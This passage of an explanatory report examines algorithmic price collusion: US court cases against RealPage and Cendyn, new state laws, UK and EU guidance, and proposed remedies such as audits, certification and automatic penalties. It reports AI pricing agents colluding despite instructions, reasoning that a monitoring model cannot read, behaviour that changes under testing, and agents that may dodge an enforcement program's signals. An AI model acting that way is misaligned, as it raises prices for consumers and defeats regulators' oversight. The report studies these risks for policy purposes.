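- Limits on daily rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord sets its own.
- RealPage may not make it harder for landlords to reject a recommendation or reward them for accepting one.
- RealPage may not use meetings of its customers to discuss pricing strategies.
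- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance for three years, which DOJ can extend by up to 18 months.

These terms address pooled data and pressure to accept recommendations, but they do not restrict the use of public data, including competitors' advertised rents, discounts and available apartments. RealPage may therefore still sell a program that tracks and responds to rivals' advertised rents. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers learned to punish price cuts using only their own profits and their rival's public prices. The settlement would not stop rent software from learning to do the same, and DOJ had not alleged that RealPage's software did so.

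### Renters and states against RealPage's customers

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in 2022, and a federal court in Tennessee took over the combined cases. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* explains that in 2023 the court let the claims proceed because companies that controlled much of the market had plausibly harmed competition by exchanging sensitive data on prices and supply.

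Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that on October 15, 2026, the court approved settlements in which 41 companies will pay renters $359.9 million. The companies deny wrongdoing. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates are right, the sum is less than a third of what landlords gained from coordination in 2019 alone.

Reports differ on whether the RealPage case is over. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes it as settled. But the order quoted there dismisses the case only "as to the Settling Defendants", and Realtid reports that the claims against RealPage and the remaining landlords continue.

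States have brought their own claims. The landlords Greystar and LivCor each settled with nine states for $7 million. New Jersey sued separately, and in May 2026 a federal judge ruled that RealPage and most of the landlords must face the state's antitrust claims. *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the judge relied on the allegation that all but one of the landlords had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage. The New Jersey judge therefore gave most weight to the landlords' alleged acceptance of recommendations, whereas the Tennessee court had emphasized the exchange of data. The District of Columbia is also suing RealPage and several landlords, but a judge has canceled the March 2027 trial date.

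### One hotel program, two appeals courts

Rainmaker, the company behind the rent software LRO, also developed pricing software for hotels. Cendyn, a hospitality technology company, bought the hotel software business in 2019. Guests sued casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City that used this software, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite results.

The Las Vegas guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. The trial judge found too little to support this, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licenses with Cendyn had together raised prices.

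In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected this argument. The licenses required hotels to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but they did not restrict how hotels priced their rooms. Hotels could refuse the software's recommendations, even though Cendyn advertised that customers accepted 90% of them. If several hotels hired the same market research firm, they might all learn that guests would pay for a late checkout and start charging for it, but they would still compete for guests. Knowing that rivals had bought the same software did not amount to an agreement either.

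The comparison with market research is not entirely convincing, because Cendyn's software also took in competitors' public prices, and Brown and MacKay show that automatic responses to rivals can raise prices. But raising prices this way would not by itself violate Section 1.

Bea left open whether the result would have been different if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared hotels' confidential data with their competitors. The court also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a provider binding control over its prices. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

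The Atlantic City guests did allege shared data, claiming that the software processed each hotel's private prices and occupancy together with its competitors'. They also alleged that Cendyn had told the hotels prices would be much higher if they all adopted the software than if each set its own. Hotels allegedly needed special permission to override a recommendation, and the guests claimed that Cendyn scored them on how often they did so.

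The trial judge dismissed this case too. The judge did not read the complaint as alleging that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Third Circuit read the complaint differently and revived the case in July 2026, holding in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) that the guests had plausibly alleged an agreement among the hotels.

The hotels' prices supported this inference. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. A casino hotel with empty rooms also loses gambling revenue, so one would expect at least some of the hotels to cut prices. The judges also pointed to a Cendyn executive who had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. According to MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals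 court rules* (2026), the judges accepted that a hotel may have good reasons to use pricing software, but saw few legitimate reasons for it to give competitors access to its data.

The hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years and argued that this was too spread out to be a conspiracy. The Third Circuit replied that AI tools adapt to new data, so collusion may begin long after a firm installs the software. If other courts agree, the purchase date will be weak evidence of when, or whether, a program started to collude.

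The Las Vegas guests had abandoned the claim that the Third Circuit allowed to proceed in the Atlantic City case, and they had not alleged that Cendyn pooled private data. The Third Circuit's ruling is therefore less of a break with the Ninth Circuit than the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) suggests. *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, also identifies pooled data as an important difference. The Atlantic City guests still have to prove their allegations, and because both cases concern the same products, the evidence they present may also show whether the Las Vegas guests overlooked their best argument.

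### The Justice Department's position in 2026

DOJ supported the guests in the Las Vegas case. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), DOJ argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm for their starting prices, even if their final prices differ. It also argued that the algorithm's provider can invite competitors to act together, and that they can accept by signing up.

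DOJ has kept to a similar view since losing that case. In July 2026 it proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the largest apartment managers in the United States. In explaining the settlement, DOJ (2026) wrote that using RealPage's software was likely to align landlords' pricing and that the landlords understood this. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* concludes that DOJ sees no need for evidence of direct communication between competitors.

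This theory goes further than the Ninth Circuit, which did not consider it enough for hotels to know about each other's software. But the landlords had also supplied private data, which the Ninth Circuit said might change its analysis. A settlement does not show that DOJ's theory is correct, because no court has to rule on it. The theory also depends on a common provider, so it would not cover two firms that separately install learning programs and share nothing.

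The Willow Bridge settlement bars both the software the company builds and the software it buys from using private data from third parties or from other Willow Bridge properties. The restriction on data from other properties makes sense because the company manages apartment buildings for different owners, who may compete with each other.

### State laws, city bans and a federal bill

California amended its antitrust law with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal, and newly prohibits coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices.

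AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under California's antitrust law. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could help customers whose only evidence at first is parallel prices, though they would still have to prove a conspiracy to win.

New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, applies only to housing. It covers software that collects data such as rents or occupancy from two or more owners or managers, processes the data, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations breaks the law, even without an agreement with its competitors.

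RealPage challenged the New York law in federal court in November 2025. It argued that the law violates its right to free speech, partly because the law also restricts advice based on public data. A ban limited to private data does not affect programs that learn from public prices, but a broader ban is more open to a free speech challenge and may also restrict ordinary market research.

In 2024, San Francisco became the first city to ban rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data. Philadelphia, Minneapolis and others followed. In 2025, RealPage sued Berkeley over its ban, also on free speech grounds. Mondaq lists Connecticut among the states with a law on algorithmic pricing. Crowell & Moring report that New Jersey enacted two laws in 2026, one on rent-setting algorithms and one on surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to charge customers different prices.

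In Congress, Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data and let courts presume an agreement when competitors share such data through an algorithm to raise prices.

The table compares these measures and shows whether they would apply to firms that install learning programs separately and use only public prices.

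| Measure | Conduct covered | Separate learning programs |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325 | Using a common pricing algorithm in a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices | Not covered without a conspiracy or coercion |
| New York's rent law | Setting rents with software that combines data from several owners or managers | Possibly covered if the program collects rivals' advertised rents |
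| Typical city bans | Setting rents with software that uses competitors' private data | Not covered |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (bill) | Using competitors' private data in pricing algorithms | Not covered |

New York's law comes closest to covering autonomous collusion because it does not require landlords to have communicated. But legislators wrote it with shared providers in mind, and a court might not apply it to a landlord whose own program only reads advertisements. Outside housing, none of these measures would make it illegal for two programs to learn to punish price cuts.

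### Guidance in Europe and Britain

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by saying that an algorithm set the price. The Commission compares the algorithm to an employee or outside consultant who works under the firm's direction or control. This helps attribute the algorithm's conduct to the firm, but there must still be an agreement or a concerted practice.

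On March 2, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced that it was investigating Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar. According to the law firm TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, the CMA suspects the hotels of sharing sensitive information, including prices, through a tool that CoStar operates. Like the American hotel cases, this one concerns competitors that use the same provider.

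Two days later, the CMA warned in *AI and Collusion* (2026) that AI could create new forms of collusion and told businesses to understand the technology behind their pricing decisions. Under separate guidance, firms are fully responsible for how their AI agents treat consumers, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026). Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

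The CMA and three other British regulators are considering whether existing powers, including market investigations, could apply to agents that exchange pricing signals or coordinate bids, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*. It describes the regulators' joint paper and lists such agents among the risks.

Market investigations could be especially useful because they do not require an agreement between firms. The CMA can order changes if it finds that a feature of a market harms competition, even if no firm has broken the law. Its predecessor used this power in 2014 to make a cement producer sell a plant, after finding that the largest producers were coordinating without an explicit agreement. The same power could in principle apply to two learning programs that keep prices high.

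According to the law firm Bristows, competition authorities increasingly ask whether a firm could have foreseen that its AI system would harm competition. Singapore's authority has published a toolkit that firms can use to check their models.

### Is there a case over self-taught collusion?

More cases about pricing software may be coming. The law firm Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* reports that the European Commission is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing and that the CMA is screening markets for algorithmic collusion. Neither statement means that an authority has accused a firm of using software that learned to collude on its own.

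The closest existing case is the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, which partly concerns a pricing program called Project Nessie. According to the FTC, the program predicted which of Amazon's price increases other online stores would follow. The FTC alleges that Amazon then raised those prices and kept them high once the other stores had followed, bringing in more than $1 billion. Amazon says that the program was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it dropped the program years ago.

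The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act and does not claim that Amazon agreed on these prices with anyone. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the claim to proceed. The case could show whether American law prohibits a firm from raising prices by exploiting its rivals' automatic responses. But the FTC alleges that Amazon built the program for this purpose. If two firms had only set their software to maximize profit, the FTC would find it much harder to show the kind of anticompetitive purpose that mattered in Ethyl.

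## Could collusive pricing be detected or prevented?

Regulators could look for collusion in how a program reacts to price cuts or in a seller's records, or they could require programs to pass tests before firms use them. They could also change what sellers earn from high prices. Most of the evidence for these proposals comes from simulations, and several of the proposals would also catch sellers that are competing.

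### Testing programs on invented price histories

Harrington proposed that competition law prohibit pricing programs with certain properties, above all those that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. Investigators can check for these properties by reading a program's code, or by feeding it invented price histories and recording what it charges, whereas they cannot directly observe a manager's thinking. Using a prohibited program would itself be the offense, so nobody would have to prove an agreement between firms.

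The Q-learning sellers that settled at 1.78 show how hard it is to define what to prohibit. When a rival cut its price to 1.58, for example, Calvano and colleagues' programs responded with about 1.54. Although this looks like retaliation, a seller that cared only about the current period and expected its rival to stay at 1.58 would charge even less, 1.52, by the test market's demand formula. The two sellers differ more before the cut, when the rival charges 1.78. The competitive seller would then charge about 1.61, while the colluding one stays at 1.78. A law against sharp reactions to price cuts could therefore penalize the competitive seller instead of the colluding one, so an investigator has to compare a program's prices across many histories.

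In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) query frozen copies of pricing programs and use the responses to draw a map, with an arrow from each pair of prices to the pair the sellers would charge next. Den Boer and colleagues' two-price market gives a simple example. If both sellers use win-stay-lose-shift, an undercut leads to a period in which both charge the low price, then both return to the high price and stay there. If both always charge the low price, every arrow leads straight to the pair of low prices.

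One of their measures, maximum betweenness, is higher when more of the routes on the map pass through a single point. Another counts the arrows that lead into the sellers' resting point. Among sellers trained with two versions of Q-learning, both measures were strongly correlated with a profit-based index of collusion. This is promising because an investigator can draw the map without sales data. But a correlation doesn't show how often the test would wrongly flag a competitive seller. In the two-price market, betweenness would also miss a pair of grim triggers, since every undercut leads directly to permanent low prices. Q-learning sellers rarely learn grim triggers, but a programmer who knew about the test could write one to evade it.

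Longer memories make testing much harder. The standard Q-learning seller remembers one period, so it can face only 225 possible histories. With a memory of ten periods, it could face about 3 × 10²³. Hartline, Long and Zhang point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a developer could also hide collusion in situations a tester is unlikely to try, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Reading the code takes expert time, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little about a neural network. A program that keeps learning may also change its behavior after it passes.

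### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing a seller's records instead of its program. A seller passes if its swap regret is low, meaning that it could have gained little by replacing each price it used with a better one while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do. The audit also applies to high prices that are not sustained by punishment. In the standard test market, two sellers charging the monopoly price each have a regret of about 0.074 per period, which is the most either could gain by undercutting the other.

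The weaker standard, external regret, is easier to evade. Suppose one seller can recognize customers who value both sellers' products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have swap regret.

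The seller has to log its price, its sales, and the probability with which its program could have chosen each price. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate what other prices would have sold. If the program had a 1% chance of charging 0.40 and sold half a unit when it did, the auditor counts 50 units for that period and zero for periods in which the program charged something else. The average comes out right, but it depends on a few heavily weighted observations. The auditor therefore adds a margin of error to the estimated regret and passes the seller only if the total is at most twice the target level. Hartline and colleagues prove that this many periods are enough:

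T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

In this formula, k is the number of possible prices, p_max the highest of them, r the target regret, α the accepted risk of error, and π the smallest probability with which the program charges any price. With ten prices up to 1, a target regret of 0.01, a π of 1% and a 5% risk of error, T is about 170 billion periods. Because the pass rule includes the margin of error, even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need more than 40 billion periods, which would take well over a year at 1,000 customers a second, each with a newly drawn price. Mild overpricing is even harder to detect. At a price of 1.56 in the test market, regret is only about 0.0024, and reducing the target to a quarter, roughly that level, multiplies the required data by sixteen.

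Hartline, Wang and Zhang refined the audit a year later, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. They recommend the refined audit for online markets with very frequent sales and leave reducing the amount of data it needs as an open problem.

A seller with high prices can pass if the auditor doesn't know its costs, because the auditor uses whichever plausible cost makes the seller's regret lowest. In the refined paper's simulations, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. At its true cost of 0.10, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, above an example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.30, its regret was about 0.003, so it would pass if the auditor considered that cost plausible, even though nobody had given the program false costs.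 The auditor could investigate the seller's actual costs, but that would bring back the case-by-case inquiry that a simple pass-or-fail rule was supposed to avoid.

An honest seller can also fail the audit. The original version requires a program to charge every price on its list occasionally, which rules out a shop that only uses prices ending in 99 cents. The refined version drops this requirement, but the auditor then makes the worst-case assumption that each untested price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller tested. If a shop found the competitive price of 0.50 and never changed it, the auditor would assume it could have sold just as much at 0.95. To pass, the shop would have to try higher prices, and the audit would count any money it lost on these trials as regret.

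Sellers with poor software would fail the test too. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are readily available, which is a fair reason for large online retailers but less so for small shops. In 2023, Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner suggested that sellers attach a "pricing wrapper", a second program that keeps the first one's regret low. Wrappers would prevent collusive pricing rather than detect it, provided that all sellers use them and they limit swap regret.

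### Certification before deployment

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from a machine-learning conference, proposes shifting the burden to firms that use language models that reason in writing before they answer. The law would presume that these agents will collude, and firms could use them for market decisions only after the agents had behaved competitively in realistic tests.

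In experiments, DeepSeek-R1 sellers tended to set high prices even when told not to collude. Researchers could also steer the agents' written reasoning toward extremely collusive or highly competitive prices, and another language model that analyzed the text could not detect the difference. If this result holds, inspectors cannot rely on what an agent writes and have to judge it by its prices.

The paper also responds to critics who say that laboratory markets are too simple. It argues that real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand, which should make collusion easier than in the laboratory. But real sellers also have unequal costs, and in Luo and colleagues' simulations collusion did not last when costs differed. Other critics argue that people may lawfully follow each other's prices, so software should be allowed to do the same. The paper replies that the law tolerates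 this only because people find it hard to sustain. That is a good argument, but it applies to any software that can collude easily, and the proposal would not require a certificate for a Q-learning program that punishes price cuts.

It is also unclear what a regulator would certify. Because a seller's set-up strongly affects its prices, Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must examine more than the prompt and the underlying model. A certificate would therefore have to cover the whole set-up and expire when the firm changed it. Test results also depend on the opponents used, since a model that charges high prices against a copy of itself may price competitively against a fast learner. A model that recognizes a test may also price more competitively than it would in a real market.

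A cheaper alternative is for firms to test their own systems. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) proposes that firms simulate a pricing agent with differently worded instructions before deploying it, and disclose the instructions they use. These tests wouldn't prove that an agent is safe, but they could catch the worst wording before it leads to higher prices for customers.

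### Instructions compared with enforcement

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in Lin and colleagues' market, where two sellers choose how much of two products to make. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. They ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes:

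- no rules against collusion
- a written prohibition in the sellers' instructions
- a public rulebook with automatic enforcement

The rulebook lists the standings a seller can have, what moves it from one to another, which sanctions follow, and how it can return to good standing. One program turns public market results into cases, and another applies the listed sanctions and keeps a permanent log. Neither program changes the quantities the sellers choose, so any improvement has to come from how the sellers respond to the rules and sanctions.

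With enforcement, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs (45) to 5.6% (5), and the average score on the paper's collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion.

A seller may be unable to obey such a prohibition even if it tries. It doesn't know the demand formula, so it can't calculate the competitive price or quantity, and making more of its cheaper product may look like ordinary efficiency. A ban on proposing minimum prices to a rival is much easier to follow. General instructions can also have too strong an effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, telling language models to avoid collusion lowered prices almost to cost.

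Of the remedies tested on language models, enforcement has the strongest evidence. The researchers did not compare their rulebook with a simple fine, so the experiment shows that sanctions work better than written instructions, but not that the rulebook is necessary. They also measured collusion mainly by how far sellers specialized and how concentrated each product's market became. The enforcement program checks for similar signs, so sellers may partly have learned to avoid those signs rather than to stop colluding. A real authority would need constant access to market data and the legal power to impose sanctions automatically.

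*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compares three remedies in the standard price market. It is a small study by one researcher, Abdullah Garra, who tested only DeepSeek-V3.1, ran each condition seven times, and describes the results as exploratory. The table shows average prices with Fish and colleagues' two versions of the instructions.

| Remedy | Profit version | Sales version | Competitive price |
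|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
| Penalty that grows with overcharging | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 |
| Third seller that prices at random around 1.47 | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 |

Under the profit version of the instructions, the penalty brought prices closer to the competitive level than the warning did, which agrees with Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' result. But Garra's statistical tests compare the two versions of the instructions under each remedy, so they don't show whether a remedy lowered prices. The third seller had the largest effect, partly because adding a competitor lowers prices anyway. Authorities can make it easier for new sellers to enter a market, but they can rarely add a seller themselves.

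Garra deducted a penalty from the profits that sellers saw, without telling them about it. The penalty rises with the average price over the last 25 periods and with each seller's accumulated overcharge, which is the gap between its price and the competitive price, multiplied by its sales. Under his formula, if both sellers kept charging the monopoly price, each would lose 0.163 of its 0.337 profit per period and end up with less than the 0.223 it would earn under competition. But if both charged 1.65, each would keep about 0.269, so the penalty reduces the gains from collusion without eliminating them. To set the penalty, a regulator would also have to know the competitive price, which is usually the hardest thing to establish.

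Penalties also require deciding which sellers to penalize, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that the seller that raises the price may not be the one that profits. In its market of Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, a penalty based on overcharge times sales would cost each DeepSeek seller about 12% more than each Gemini seller. A rule against leading prices upward would punish only the Gemini sellers, which kept the price up but earned less.

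### Why a list of banned words would fail

A regulator that banned phrases such as "avoid price wars" from sellers' instructions might not stop wording from raising prices. Fish and colleagues' profit version had no such wording, and it still led to much higher prices than the sales version.

Jain and Kiran's experiment suggests that a ban could even remove the wrong words. Two Gemini sellers chose quantities of two products for ten rounds. When their instructions told them to use "aggressive tactics" and dominate the market, they took five rounds to partially divide the products between them. When the instructions asked for efficient production and a balance of supply and demand, they divided the products completely after two rounds. A compliance officer would probably have deleted "dominate the market" and approved "optimize production quantities". However, this was an informal test by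 two engineers, the instructions differed in many phrases at once, and specialization isn't always collusion.

The same sentence may also affect different models differently, and Lee and Park found hints of this in small tests. A list of banned words might then need revision for every new model, and firms could comply with it while their prices stayed high. Requiring firms to keep their instructions on file makes more sense, because an investigator could then rerun the agent with the exact wording.

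### Training the agent differently

Developers could change the model itself. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o by training the finished model further on a small set of examples. These came from simple economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with the best choices worked out mathematically. The "rational" version learned to maximize its own payoff, while the "moral" version also learned to take into account what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

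They then had the models set prices in a market with two sellers:

| Model | Wording that favors high prices | Wording that favors competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Rational version | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| Moral version | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

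Training reduced both the high prices and the effect of wording, even though the examples were not about pricing. But no version priced competitively under both wordings. The moral version's low prices are also hard to explain. Two sellers who ask which price would be best if both charged it would arrive at the monopoly price, unless they also considered their customers. A developer who doesn't know why the training lowered prices can't be sure it will lower them in another market.

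A firm also has little reason to buy a model that charges less than competition requires. The certification paper reports early success in training agents to set competitive prices, but training could also steer them toward collusion without leaving visible traces in their reasoning.

### Platform rules that reward price cuts

Online marketplaces decide which sellers customers see first. In a 2023 paper in *Econometrica*, the economists Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied rules that give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices. In their theory, simple versions of these rules can help buyers even if sellers collude. In their simulations with Q-learning sellers, however, achieving low prices could require rules that also depend on past prices.

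The standard test market shows why a rule based only on current prices may not prevent collusion. Suppose the platform shows only the cheaper seller, or both if their prices are equal. Undercutting a rival at the monopoly price would then earn up to 0.55, compared with 0.41 without the rule. But the price war that followed would also hurt sellers more, because competition to be the only visible seller would push profits close to zero. These effects nearly cancel out, so a grim trigger can still sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor δ is about 0.39 or more, almost the same threshold as without the rule. If a price cut instead earned a seller extra visibility for several periods, its rival would find it harder to punish the cut.

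Such rules don't require proof of collusion or access to anyone's software, but they only work where a platform controls what customers see, which excludes petrol stations and most landlords. Buyers also lose variety. Under the demand formula, one visible seller charging 1.75 leaves buyers no better off than two sellers both charging the monopoly price of 1.925. Sellers also adapt, much as repricing companies on Amazon used resets to escape price wars.

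### The cost of blocking useful responses

Another way to prevent collusion is to limit the data that pricing algorithms can use. Ezrachi and Stucke have called for such limits and for action on market transparency. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports this approach. In its simulations, sellers change prices at different times, and whether they collude depends strongly on which information their prices respond to. Hiding rivals' prices also lowered prices in several of the experiments with language models.

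But competition also depends on these responses. Suppose one seller's cost in the test market falls from 1 to 0.80. Under competition, it would lower its price to about 1.35, and its rival would cut its own from 1.47 to 1.42. If the rival were not allowed to react, its price would stay at 1.47. The first seller would then face less pressure and charge 1.38, so buyers would pay more for both products. A ban on all responses to rivals' prices is therefore worth considering only where collusion is likely and costs rarely change. Rules aimed at one kind of response, such as following price increases but not price cuts, would do less damage.

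The proposals differ in what they require and in which harmless behavior they might suppress:

| Proposal | What it requires | Evidence | Harmless behavior at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing programs on price histories | A copy of the program | Simulations with Q-learning | Matching a rival's price cut |
| Regret audit | Detailed logs and a narrow range of possible costs | Proofs and simulations | Keeping a steady price |
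| Certification | Realistic tests, repeated after every change | Experiments that show the risk, not that certification works | Small firms' use of pricing agents |
| Instructions against collusion | A few sentences | Mixed results | Ordinary profitable pricing |
| Automatic penalties | Constant market data and a competitive benchmark | 90 runs per regime, plus one small study | Specializing in cheaper products |
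| Different training | Control over the model | One fine-tuned model and early results from another | Charging enough to make a normal profit |
| Platform rules | A platform that controls visibility | Theory and Q-learning simulations | Charging more for a better product |
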